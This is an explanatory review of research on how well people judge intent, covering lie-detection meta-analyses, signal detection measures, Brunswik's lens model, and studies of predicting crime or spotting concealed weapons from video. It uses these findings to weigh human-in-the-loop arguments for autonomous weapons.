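# How accurately people judge intent, and what that means for comparing AI with them

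## What does it mean to judge intent accurately?

Judging intent means working out what another person aims to do from behaviour, words and context. Police officers do it when a driver reaches into a glovebox, and soldiers do it when a car fails to slow at a checkpoint. Software now does some of this work, most controversially in weapons that select and strike targets. A common proposal for controlling such software is to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each decision before the system acts. One reason defenders of this proposal give is that people, unlike machines, can read intentions.

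Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a police officer can relate to a suspect as another human being, which helps the officer read what the suspect means to do, while a weapon without emotions or cultural knowledge would miss small behavioural clues. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about surrender, saying that the context that gives a gesture its meaning "can only be reliably assessed by humans". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues more generally that people understand and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot and that nobody can write down as rules. It treats this as a benefit in addition to having someone to hold responsible.

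Whether people can judge intent accurately is an empirical question. If a soldier reads intentions correctly nine times in ten, that is a good reason to require the soldier's approval, but if the soldier does barely better than chance, the requirement needs another reason, such as responsibility for the outcome. The ICRC gives no error rate for its statement about context, and it concedes that deciding who is protected from attack is already complex for people. The claim that machines do worse also needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same task, to compare the machine against.

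### Four judgments that look like one

People can't observe an intention, so they infer it from what they can observe, such as a hand movement or a sentence. Some psychologists think movement reveals more than this suggests. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2014), in *The visible face of intention*, argue that intentions become "visible" in the flow of a person's motion. When Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, tested observers on simple motor acts, the observers did pick up some of the features that distinguish one intention from another. But these features are still only evidence of an intention, and evidence can mislead. Often the evidence lies outside the movement. *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots* gives the example of someone reaching for a drawer while a closed bottle of wine stands on the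 table. We guess from the bottle that the person wants a bottle opener and not a fork.

Debates about intent tend to run together four judgments that call for different evidence:

- **What an object is.** Is that a rifle or a broom handle, an enemy submarine or a merchant ship?
- **What a person is doing.** Is the soldier putting the rifle down or bringing it up to the shoulder? The ICRC warns that the two movements could look alike to a weapon's sensors.
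- **What the person intends.** The ICRC's example is a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who steals for personal gain remains protected from attack. A thief who steals to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and may lawfully come under attack while doing so. The visible act is the same in both cases, so a sharper camera would not settle the matter.
- **Whether the person is sincere.** A speaker may be lying, and raised hands may be a trick.

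A score on one of these judgments is a poor guide to performance on another. Software that finds every rifle in a video has not judged anyone's purpose, and a person who is bad at spotting liars might still be good at seeing that a man is about to throw a punch. Soldiers seldom make these judgments separately. US military rules of engagement define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, and to recognize such a threat a soldier may have to identify the object, the movement and the purpose together.

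### Scoring a judge

Any score requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was true. Experimenters get it by telling some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth. Ground truth is much harder to get outside the laboratory. If a soldier shoots a man who was carrying a rifle, an investigator can establish that the rifle was real and loaded, but nobody will ever learn whether the man would have fired it.

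When the true intent is known, two rates describe the judge's accuracy. The hit rate, H, is the share of real cases that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags. Neither rate is much use alone, since a guard who treats every visitor as an attacker has a perfect hit rate.

Lie detection is a well-measured example. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which people judged strangers' statements without training or equipment. The judges called 47% of the lies deceptive. They accepted 61% of the truths and called the other 39% deceptive. So H is 0.47, F is 0.39, and average accuracy is (47 + 61) / 2 = 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

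Percentage correct mixes up two properties of a judge that signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, keeps apart. Suppose that every statement leaves the judge with an impression of dishonesty, sometimes strong and sometimes weak. Plot the impressions left by lies and those left by truths, and you get two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

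d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the lie-detection figures, d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20. A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell lies from truths at all. At 0.20 the two curves still share about 92% of their area. (Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and then averaged, which gave 0.24.)

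The other property is the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a judge requires before saying "lie", "hostile" or "surrendering". Lowering it raises both hits and false alarms and leaves d′ unchanged. The judges in these experiments showed truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Thresholds also differed a good deal between studies. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to accept fewer of the truths (the correlation was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed much more in how suspicious their judges were than in how well the judges could tell lies from truths.

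A judge that can tell two kinds of message apart may still label them badly if its threshold is wrong. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial language models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and also collected confidence ratings. None of the models labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But given a random AI message and a random human message, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI message as more likely to be AI between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its ratings contained usable evidence, but its threshold for labelling a message as AI was too high. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20% to 34%, which is worse than guessing. Changing its threshold would not have fixed this, because it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI.

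### Ten thousand statements

An officer who has just accused somebody wants to know something else: how likely is the accusation to be right? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends on H and F, and also on the base rate, p, which is how common the thing looked for is among all the cases judged:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that the judges from the lie-detection studies hear 10,000 statements, of which 1% are lies.

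| | Called deceptive | Called truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Truths | 3,861 | 6,039 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,908 | 6,092 | 10,000 |

The judges make 3,908 accusations, and 47 of them, or about 1.2%, are right. Any given statement had a 1% chance of being a lie, so a statement the judges call a lie is only slightly more likely to be one.

The same judges have a much higher PPV in the laboratory, where experimenters usually make half of the statements lies. At that base rate the formula gives a PPV of about 55%. Bond and DePaulo found almost the same figure in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, where 55.84% of "lie" verdicts were correct. The PPV is 55% rather than 1.2% only because lies are more common in the laboratory. At a base rate of 10%, it would be about 12%.

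If the judges raised their threshold until they wrongly accused only 1% of truth-tellers, with d′ still at 0.20, they would accuse 99 honest speakers instead of 3,861. But they would catch fewer than two of the 100 liars, and the PPV would rise only to about 1.7%. To make half of their accusations right while still catching 47 liars, they would need a d′ of about 2.5, roughly twelve times what they have.

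Overall accuracy is misleading here too. The judges in the table are right about 6,086 statements, or 61%. That is higher than their laboratory average only because most of the statements are true and the judges are better at recognizing true statements than lies. Someone who believed everybody would score 99% without detecting a single lie.

The 1% base rate is invented, and the example assumes that people keep judging in the same way when lies are rare. They might become more trusting, which would move the threshold. How well people and machines adjust to a base rate is also worth measuring. When Laubrock told language models the base rate, the raw versions shifted their answers less than the information warranted, and most of the versions with further training as assistants shifted theirs more than it warranted.

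### Weak cues and wrong cues

A low d′ shows that a judge fails but not why. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century lens model separates two explanations. In the model, the judge infers a fact from observable signs called cues, which act as the lens. A cue's validity is how closely it goes with the fact, and its utilisation is how closely the judge's verdicts follow it. A judge can fail because the behaviour carries few valid cues, or because the judge relies on the wrong ones.

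Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, put this to work on lies. Take the amount of detail in a statement. Its correlation with lying is −0.20, because liars give somewhat fewer details, and its correlation with being judged a liar is −0.37. Judges use this cue in the right direction and lean on it harder than it deserves. For many cues at once, Hartwig and Bond split accuracy, expressed as the correlation between verdicts and facts, into three factors:

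accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the verdicts) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 means that people go by roughly the right signs. Their accuracy is limited mainly by the 0.36, which reflects that liars do not behave very differently from honest people. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, in which the cues predicted the facts at 0.80 and people reached an accuracy of 0.56. However, nobody measured the 0.93 directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers by assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated.

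On these numbers, even a judge who used the cues perfectly would improve only from 0.21 to 0.36. That limit applies to the cues researchers thought to record, so a judge who used other cues might exceed it. On one deception dataset discussed in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people scored 51% and an AI system scored 87%, so the material contained cues to deception that people missed. It is unclear whether those cues would work on other lies.

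Studies of movement have the same ambiguity. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* summarizes earlier experiments as showing that untrained observers can read some, but not all, of the information a reach contains about upcoming actions. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, viewers watching from a natural viewpoint could not reliably tell whether someone was grasping an object to drink from it or to put it elsewhere. The movements may have carried too little information, or the viewers may have failed to use it, and the experiment could not show which.

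When comparing people with machines, it matters a great deal whether people misjudge intent because valid cues are scarce or because they misuse the cues they have. If valid cues are scarce, a machine with the same view will struggle too, and so will the person checking it. The remedy then is better evidence, so Hartwig and Bond recommend increasing the behavioural differences between liars and truth-tellers rather than teaching lie-catchers what to look for. If people misuse the cues, a machine could do much better than its supervisor. The same distinction applies to arguments for human skill. The ICRC worries that a surrendering soldier and an attacking one could look alike once reduced to sensor inputs. Much of that worry is about which cues reach the judge, and an operator who approves strikes from the same sensor feed also lacks the cues lost in that reduction. Human Rights Watch's point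 about emotions is about how cues are used, so if true, it would hold even when person and machine see the same thing.

A machine can also register a valid cue but fail to use it. Laubrock could tell from the internal states of several raw language models, almost without error, whether a negated statement was true, although the models' own answers made poor use of that information. Further training corrected those answers, but training does not always generalise. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training data, its judgments of human and AI authorship improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed for chat messages. A machine's good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

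The cues people give may also depend on who or what is observing them. Human Rights Watch points out that a person confronted by an armed machine might not know how to behave, and might show fear that the machine would take for a threat. If so, footage of people facing human officers would be a poor test of how well a machine judges the intent of people facing it.

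## How well do people detect lies?

Most of what researchers know about human lie detection comes from experiments like those that Bond and DePaulo pooled from 206 published and unpublished reports, dating from 1941 to 2005. In total, 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers and had to decide immediately whether they were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people, usually college students, judged 16 statements of just under a minute each.

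People correctly judge 54% of statements on average (47% of lies and 61% of truths), and accuracy varies little between studies. Average scores ranged from 31% to 73% across the 292 groups of judges who gave a plain verdict of lie or truth, but more than three quarters of the groups scored above 50% and fewer than one in seven above 60%. The extreme scores came from small experiments, and the largest experiment in the collection, with more than 10,000 judgments, produced an average of 54.3%. When Bond and DePaulo removed the variation that comes from testing only a few dozen people at a time, the standard deviation between studies was 4.5 percentage points.

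Accuracy depends somewhat on the evidence judges get. Judges scored 50.5% with silent video, barely better than guessing, but 53% with sound alone and 54% with sound and picture. They also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Accuracy rose from 52% to 56% when judges first saw how the speaker normally behaves, in experiments that tested the effect directly.

It would be wrong to treat 54% accuracy as chance. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyses 14 experiments from five countries, with 32,776 judgments, and describes human performance as poor in absolute terms but substantially better than chance. Bond and DePaulo likewise point out that, relative to the spread among judges, the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But a four-point advantage looks large by that measure because judges differ so little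 from one another. It gives little help to an officer who has to decide whether one speaker is lying.

### Are some people good at it?

The 54% average doesn't seem to hide a few gifted lie-catchers among many people who guess. In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo estimated that speakers vary about seven times as much in how easy they are to read as judges vary in how well they read them, according to Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021). Age, education, cognitive ability and experience do not predict who will detect lies well.

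Levine, Daiku and Masip analyze data from an experiment in which 50 people served as both speakers and judges. Each person answered eight short questions, lying in four of the answers, and judged nearly everyone else's answers. Accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across speakers but only 3 points across judges. Most of those 3 points may be luck. Over the 392 verdicts each judge gave, someone with a true accuracy of 55% would typically score about 2.5 points above or below it by chance.

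Professionals do no better. The 2006 meta-analysis included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists and auditors. They averaged 54.5%, against 53.3% for everyone else, and the gap shrank to half a percentage point once Bond and DePaulo allowed for other differences between the studies. In 20 comparisons where professionals and lay people judged the same statements, the professionals had no advantage. They were a little more suspicious, accepting 52% of statements as true, compared with 56% for lay people. In signal detection terms, experience seems to move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Trust works similarly. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes earlier large-scale work in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

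If an agency tests its staff on a short set of videos to pick the best judges of lies, somebody will always score 70%, but that person will most likely score about 54% on the next set.

### Weak signs of lying

Hartwig and Bond's lens-model analysis, which traced low accuracy mainly to the weakness of the cues, also shows that people rely on different cues from the ones they name. When people in 58 countries were asked how to spot a liar, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51 of them. But when Hartwig and Bond compared speakers' behaviour with the verdicts judges actually gave, they found that gaze mattered less than a general impression of the speaker.

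| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Tells a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Across 57 cues, the average strength of the link with lying was 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the link with being judged a liar. Judges overreacted to faint signs, but mostly in the right direction. They also tended to rely more on the cues that were more strongly linked to lying (the correlation across cues was 0.59, and 0.72 when the same experiment had measured both links). Hartwig and Bond found no cue that reliably pointed to honesty but that judges took as a sign of lying.

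So the data favour weak cues over wrong cues as the explanation, though perhaps less decisively than the headline result suggests. When Hartwig and Bond replaced the assumption of unrelated errors behind their figure of 0.93 with values typical of other kinds of judgment, the match between the cues people use and the cues that work fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still high. But it leaves some room for bad habits, such as taking an incompetent manner for dishonesty. (Only three small samples had tested competence against actual lying, so the −0.02 in the table is itself uncertain.)

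Even the cues that seem to work may not be dependable. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared the results of successive meta-analyses. In 1981, the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths was 2.26 standard deviations, a very large effect. By 2003, with many more studies, it was 0.21. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Levine found that, in general, the more often researchers had studied a cue, the smaller its effect.

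His explanation is that cues to lying exist but vary with the speaker and the lie. One speaker may well give away a particular lie by pausing, for instance, while the next pauses when being honest. Averaged over many speakers, the effects cancel. Levine and colleagues encountered this problem in a 2005 training experiment. They taught one group four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, a second group four useless cues, and a third group nothing. The first group did worst. When the researchers later coded the statements, three of the four supposedly valid cues were significantly related to lying in the wrong direction. In a later experiment, they taught cues that they had first checked in the same statements the judges would see. Accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, but useless training raised it to 56%.

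Training in general produces gains of about this size. In one meta-analysis that Levine reviews, trained judges were right 58% of the time and untrained judges 54%. A later one found that training improved accuracy only on lies. Trainees may simply have become more likely to judge that someone is lying.

Levine also thinks he knows why average accuracy is slightly above 50% and not exactly 50%: a small share of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, and nearly everyone else is unreadable. Suppose that judges call 39% of statements lies when they have nothing to go on, and that one liar in eight is completely transparent. The judges will then catch all of the transparent liars and 39% of the others, which comes to about 47% of lies, the same rate that Bond and DePaulo found.

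If Levine is right that a few liars are transparent, a judge who accuses only the most suspicious-looking speakers could be right quite often. Under the picture of two overlapping bell curves, the same judge would gain very little. But the strategy only works if honest people rarely look as suspicious as the transparent liars, and Levine's own research on demeanour finds that certain people come across as dishonest whatever they say.

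### The habit of believing

Weak cues explain why judges cannot separate lies from truths, but not why they make more mistakes about lies than about truths. Levine's truth-default theory, which he summarizes on his website (Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*), holds that people presume honesty when they communicate, usually without considering any alternative. *The Brunswik Lens Model* describes how they stop presuming it. A trigger, such as several suspicious cues at once, arouses suspicion, and the listener starts to scrutinize what the speaker is saying. The listener decides it is a lie if the evidence passes their threshold, and otherwise goes back to believing the speaker.

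Levine regards believing people by default as sensible. Most people lie infrequently, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so a listener who does this is usually right and can get on with the conversation, but will occasionally believe a liar.

On this view the 54% figure is partly a product of how researchers build their tests. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies. Because people do better on truths, their overall accuracy depends on the mix. Levine and Hee Sun Park's model of this is a weighted average, in which t is the share of statements that are true:

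accuracy = t × (accuracy on truths) + (1 − t) × (accuracy on lies)

In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, people correctly judged 61.3% of true statements and 47.6% of lies, before rounding. At those rates, overall accuracy is about 54% when half of the statements are true, 60% when nine in ten are true and 49% when one in ten is true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits the data using truth-default theory and discusses the implications of test sets that are half lies and half truths.

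Experiments support the model. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 568 participants in all, that varied the share of lies. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, whether the judges talked to the speaker or only watched. We would expect this if people keep roughly the same threshold however common lies are, so the rise in accuracy doesn't indicate better judgment. Readers can therefore learn little from a single accuracy percentage unless they also know the mix of lies and truths.

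People are also better at recognizing truths than lies in other settings. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), 217 Arabic-speaking observers each judged one interviewee. They correctly identified 79% of the truth-tellers and 47% of the liars.

People probably catch an even smaller share of lies as they hear them outside the laboratory. An experimenter who asks "lie or truth?" has already raised the possibility of a lie. Bond and DePaulo suspect for this reason that their figures understate how trusting people are in daily life, where they hear much without considering whether it is true.

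### Is the laboratory unfair to judges?

There is little evidence that lies are much easier to detect when the stakes are high. Critics have long objected that students lying about their favourite holiday have nothing to lose, and the psychologist Paul Ekman argues that high stakes expose liars because fear and guilt show in their behaviour. But in the studies Bond and DePaulo collected, judges scored 53.9% when the speakers had some incentive to succeed and 53.4% when they had none. In 20 experiments that varied the incentive directly, lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers had more incentive (by 0.17 standard deviations). The incentive clearly made speakers look dishonest, even when they were telling the truth. In silent video, judges took unmotivated speakers to be truthful 54% of the time and motivated ones 47% of the time.

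That finding should worry anyone whose job is to question frightened people. It also shows why the argument about stakes is hard to settle. Levine complains that the argument tends to be circular, because researchers treat a failure to find cues as proof that the stakes were too low. He has a point, but no laboratory can reproduce the position of someone facing a life sentence. The closest evidence comes from studies of real high-stakes lies, including lies told by murderers. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies was also within a few points of 50%.

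Talking to the speaker doesn't by itself make judges more accurate, although another complaint about the studies is that judges usually can't do so. In 11 studies that compared people talking to the liar with people watching, the difference in accuracy was not significant, and the people in the conversation were more inclined to believe what they heard. Levine describes a related result called the "probing effect". Observers who see someone questioned find that person more credible than if the same answer had been given without questions, but they become no more accurate.

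The objection that judges can't check anything is much stronger, and Bond and DePaulo largely accept it. When people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They found a document or heard from a third party, often days or months later, or the liar confessed. Experimenters deliberately remove this evidence, along with any knowledge of the speaker's motives. They also make everyone lie, including people who would normally refuse. The 54% is a fair measure of how well people read behaviour, but a poor guide to how often they eventually find out the truth.

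Finally, people might sense more than they report. Hartwig and Bond review research on indirect measures, in which the experimenter asks about something other than lying. In one study of same-sex friends, judges' explicit verdicts were inaccurate, but the judges felt more suspicious when they watched a lie than when they watched a truth. A meta-analysis found that judges were more confident in their verdicts on truthful statements, whichever verdict they gave. These effects probably don't make people good at detecting lies. Unconscious impressions have to come from the same faint behaviour as conscious ones, and Hartwig and Bond expect only modest gains from relying on intuition. The officer would also need a way to act on a suspicion that contradicts his own verdict.

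### Asking instead of watching

If liars and honest people behave almost alike, an interviewer can try to make them behave differently. Several methods do this by exploiting different weaknesses in the liar's position.

The strategic use of evidence depends on the liar not knowing what the interviewer knows. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all participants touched a briefcase, and some stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, both thieves and innocent people gave a plausible reason for having touched it, and judges could not tell them apart. When interviewers did not mention the fingerprints and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many thieves denied having been near it. This gave judges a statement that contradicted a known fact, which is much better evidence of lying than a nervous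 manner.

Other methods make lying harder. Inventing a story and keeping it consistent takes effort, so an extra task should trouble a liar more than someone who is remembering. In one experiment, interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order. The differences between liars and truth-tellers grew, and judges told them apart more accurately. Another method uses memory aids from the cognitive interview, a police technique for helping witnesses remember more. The aids help an honest speaker recall real details, but a liar has to invent them and risk a mistake.

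A 2017 meta-analysis by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues put average accuracy at about 70% for interviews that raise the mental effort of lying or draw out more information. There is reason to treat this figure as provisional. Levine, Daiku and Masip note that in about 40% of the studies, each judge gave only one verdict. A study with 50 judges would then have only 50 data points, and results from so few judgments vary widely. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, scores this high occurred only in small studies. Still, there is good reason to expect these methods to work, because they are designed to strengthen the cues to lying, and weak cues were the main limit on judges' accuracy.

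Structured content analysis changes how an interview is judged, not how it is conducted. Trained coders score a transcript for set features, such as the amount of detail, and the scores determine the verdict. Research on combining cues gives an idea of how much this could improve accuracy. Levine (2018) reports on a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond of 144 attempts to separate lies from truths statistically, using whatever verbal or nonverbal cues the researchers had coded. The average success rate was 67.9%.

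Levine doubts that anyone could achieve this in practice. If a researcher codes ten cues in 100 interviews and has a computer find the weights that best separate the liars, those weights will partly reflect chance details of the interviews, such as a liar who happened to cough. This is overfitting, and researchers can detect it by applying the same weights to new interviews. Few do so, and because the cues that distinguish liars vary between studies, Levine expects accuracy to drop a good deal when they try. A figure close to 70% for coded cues is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy to expect in practice.

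A simpler method is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is. According to Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, total detail is the best of the often-studied verbal cues, with truth-tellers giving more detail than liars by 0.55 standard deviations. If the amount of detail follows a bell curve in both groups, a judge who puts the cut-off exactly halfway between them will be right about 61% of the time. Using this one cue is more accurate than 54%, partly because the judge no longer pays attention to things like apparent competence. Reaching 70% on detail alone would require a gap of about 1.05 standard deviations, so the method needs an interview that first draws the detail out. Setting the cut-off is also hard, because an officer with one statement has no obvious way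 of knowing how much an honest person would have said. Vrij and colleagues say that practitioners often tell them the measure is of no use.

More refined verbal cues are hard to teach. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (2024) trained people to look for complications, which are details that make a story more complicated than it needs to be. Trainees found only 29% of the complications in the transcripts and often marked details that were not complications. They were no better than untrained people at telling lies from truths. Knowing what to look for seems to help mainly with honest speakers. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) tested 246 people and found that those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements as slightly more credible, but did not find such a difference in how they rated lies.

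Levine concludes that expertise in lie detection exists, but that researchers had been testing the wrong skill. Experts know which questions will produce a useful answer in a given context, but may be no better than students at judging someone by watching their face. This would explain why the professionals in Bond and DePaulo's studies did so badly, since nearly all of them were watching recordings of interviews they had not conducted. It also fits an airport trial in which questioning passengers worked far better than looking for suspicious behaviour. It means, however, that skill at questioning people about one kind of event may not carry over to another.

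### The baseline depends on the task

People who watch or listen to a stranger and cannot intervene judge 54% of statements correctly when half are lies and half are truths, a d′ of about 0.24. This baseline applies to police officers as much as to students. With only silent video, accuracy is close to 50%. Software can beat people in that condition by doing only slightly better than chance, so anyone who reports that lie-detection software beats people should say which condition the people were in.

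For a trained interviewer who can choose the questions and hold back evidence, a reasonable estimate of accuracy is about 70%, though this figure is much less certain. It describes people using a particular method under favourable conditions, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of human intuition. Neither percentage applies to an investigator who has weeks to check records and find witnesses, because that is a different task.

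An interviewer who is right about 70% of lies and 70% of truths has a d′ of about 1.05, more than four times the figure for passive judges, who are right about 54% of the time. But if lies were rare, most of this interviewer's accusations would still be wrong. Among 10,000 statements of which 100 are lies, the interviewer would catch 70 liars and wrongly accuse 2,970 honest people, so only about 2.3% of the accusations would be correct. If one statement in ten were a lie, about 21% would be correct. On these numbers, a good interviewer's suspicion is a reason to look for evidence, but it is rarely enough to act on by itself.

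## Can people tell from behaviour who is armed or about to attack?

People are fairly good at seeing that a fight is about to start but very bad at seeing that a stranger is carrying a hidden gun. Researchers have tested these judgments much less often than lie detection. A guard watching a crowd usually has less to go on than someone judging a lie, because the people he watches aren't answering questions and most of them have done nothing yet.

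### The seconds before a crime

In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 clips from British street cameras to 50 professional observers and 50 untrained ones. Eighteen clips led up to a fight or vandalism, 18 showed closely matched scenes in which no crime followed, and 64 showed a variety of ordinary scenes. The crime clips stopped before the crime, and observers rated every clip on a six-point scale. Both groups could tell the crime clips from the matched clips and from the ordinary ones. Gestures and body position were particularly useful clues.

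*Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* (Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, 2017) reports that the professionals classified 69.5% of the crime and matched clips correctly, and the untrained observers 72%. If the mistakes fell equally on both kinds of clip, 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, the same as for a trained interviewer judging lies. Experience made no visible difference. However, most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment did not rule out that women are better at the task, so a sex difference might have hidden some benefit of experience.

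Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that the 2004 experiment's method had hidden an advantage of experience. The last frame stayed on the screen for five seconds. An experienced observer may know where to look just before a punch, but a frozen picture gives a novice time to find the same clue. In earlier driving research, experienced drivers predicted what would happen next better than novices when the screen suddenly went black, but not when the picture froze.

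Crundall and Eyre-Jackson therefore showed 20 clips, half of them leading to a crime, to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Some participants saw each clip end in a frozen frame and others saw it cut to black. Participants recognized 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones, a d′ of about 1.0. With the black screen, the officers seemed to tell the clips apart better than the public did, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.078). There was clearer evidence that officers had a much lower threshold for predicting a crime. The researchers suggest that officers see more crime at work and so expect more of it, or that they learn on the job to prefer a false alarm to a missed attack.

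The best evidence of expertise came from a follow-up question in which participants chose which of four crimes was about to happen. Officers were right 55.7% of the time and the public 49.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

These experiments probably overstate how skilled the observers are. In one of the Nottingham clips, a man has already pulled back his arm to throw a punch. Several of the harmless clips came from the same footage as the crimes, but from before the troublemakers arrived. Participants could therefore do well just by noticing trouble. A guard often has the harder job of telling an argument that will end in violence from one that will not.

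Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of clips. In *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, Grant and Williams (2011) gave a similar task to 12 camera operators and 12 inexperienced observers, using 24 scenes. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report that the operators scored 55.5% and the inexperienced observers 46.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each experiment included only 10 to 18 crimes, so a few obvious ones can raise the average considerably, and 70% is therefore a rough figure for favourable conditions.

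Even at that accuracy, if only 1% of the scenes that control-room operators watched led to a crime, about 98% of their alarms would be false.

### Guns, devices and handkerchiefs

Hidden weapons are much harder to detect. *Detecting a concealed weapon or threat is not easy* (2017), Iowa State University's account of work by Dawn Sweet, Christian Meissner and Dominick Atkinson, describes three experiments comparing police officers with students. Each experiment used staged videos and about 100 participants.

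In the first experiment, participants watched a man walk into a courthouse and decided whether he had a gun. They did better than chance, but mainly because they were good at recognizing when he was unarmed. In the second, they watched three men walk through a crowd and decided whether one of them had an unstable device in his backpack. They were right about the group in 73% of trials, but picked the right man in only 44%. Choosing one of the three at random would succeed a third of the time. (The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the groups included a carrier.)

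*The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, 2025) reports the sizes of these effects as 0.27 and 0.47. These numbers measure how far the average participant scored above chance, relative to the spread between participants, and are not d′ values. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means that about 61% of participants beat chance.

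In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that one of two men was carrying a device and asked which. Participants were right 50% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 53%. This is the cleanest of the three tests, because someone who must choose between two men can't gain or lose by being generally suspicious. For a choice of this kind, signal detection theory gives

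share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a point on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. Even at the top of the interval, 53%, d′ is only about 0.11. That is roughly half the figure for lie detection, which was already poor.

Police experience didn't help. Officers and students scored about the same in all three experiments, and in the third the less experienced officers did better than the veterans. The researchers attribute this to expectations that officers pick up on the job. In later work that Adiarte and colleagues also review, Sweet and other colleagues asked 50 officers and 70 students to spot people hiding a handkerchief. Both groups did badly, the officers somewhat worse than the students. In an earlier test, eight camera operators and eight lay people had to tell hidden guns from hidden bottles. The two groups did not differ significantly, though a test that small could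 easily miss a difference.

The most likely explanation is that the cues are weak. Unlike throwing a punch, carrying a gun in a waistband requires no distinctive movement. Sweet suspects that people touch or glance at the place where they have hidden something, but says that nobody has shown these signs to be reliable. In a later study using the lens model, she concluded that a few reliable cues would hardly be enough to distinguish people who were hiding something from people who weren't.

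All these videos were staged, and a real bomber might be more frightened than an actor. But a frightened traveller with nothing to hide may look much the same. Meissner advises treating odd behaviour as a reason to talk to someone, and he thinks a simple conversation would reveal the innocent cause in many cases.

### Why the reviews sound bleaker

Two reviews of this research found lower accuracy than the street-camera experiments did. In *How robust is the evidence base*, Marchment and Gill (2023) screened 7,033 studies for CREST, a British research centre funded by the Home Office and the intelligence agencies. They kept 11 and concluded that accuracy "appears to be around chance level", with no significant difference between experts and novices. Adiarte and colleagues started with 14,812 records and kept four studies. They concluded that most participants performed at chance and that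 trained staff were not much better than lay people at detecting hidden objects or threats.

The reviews differ mainly because they combine different tasks. Three of the four studies in the 2025 review concern detecting hidden objects, which people do badly. That review omits Troscianko's experiment, which seems to meet its stated inclusion criteria. Marchment and Gill do cite the experiment, so "around chance" is a loose summary of results that range from about 50% to 70%.

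Viewers of the Nottingham clips averaged 69% when asked whether a crime was coming. The scores for naming the crime from four options were lower, at 55.7% and 49.6%. Adiarte and colleagues mistakenly present these lower scores as accuracy at detecting a threat, which makes the public's judgements look close to chance.

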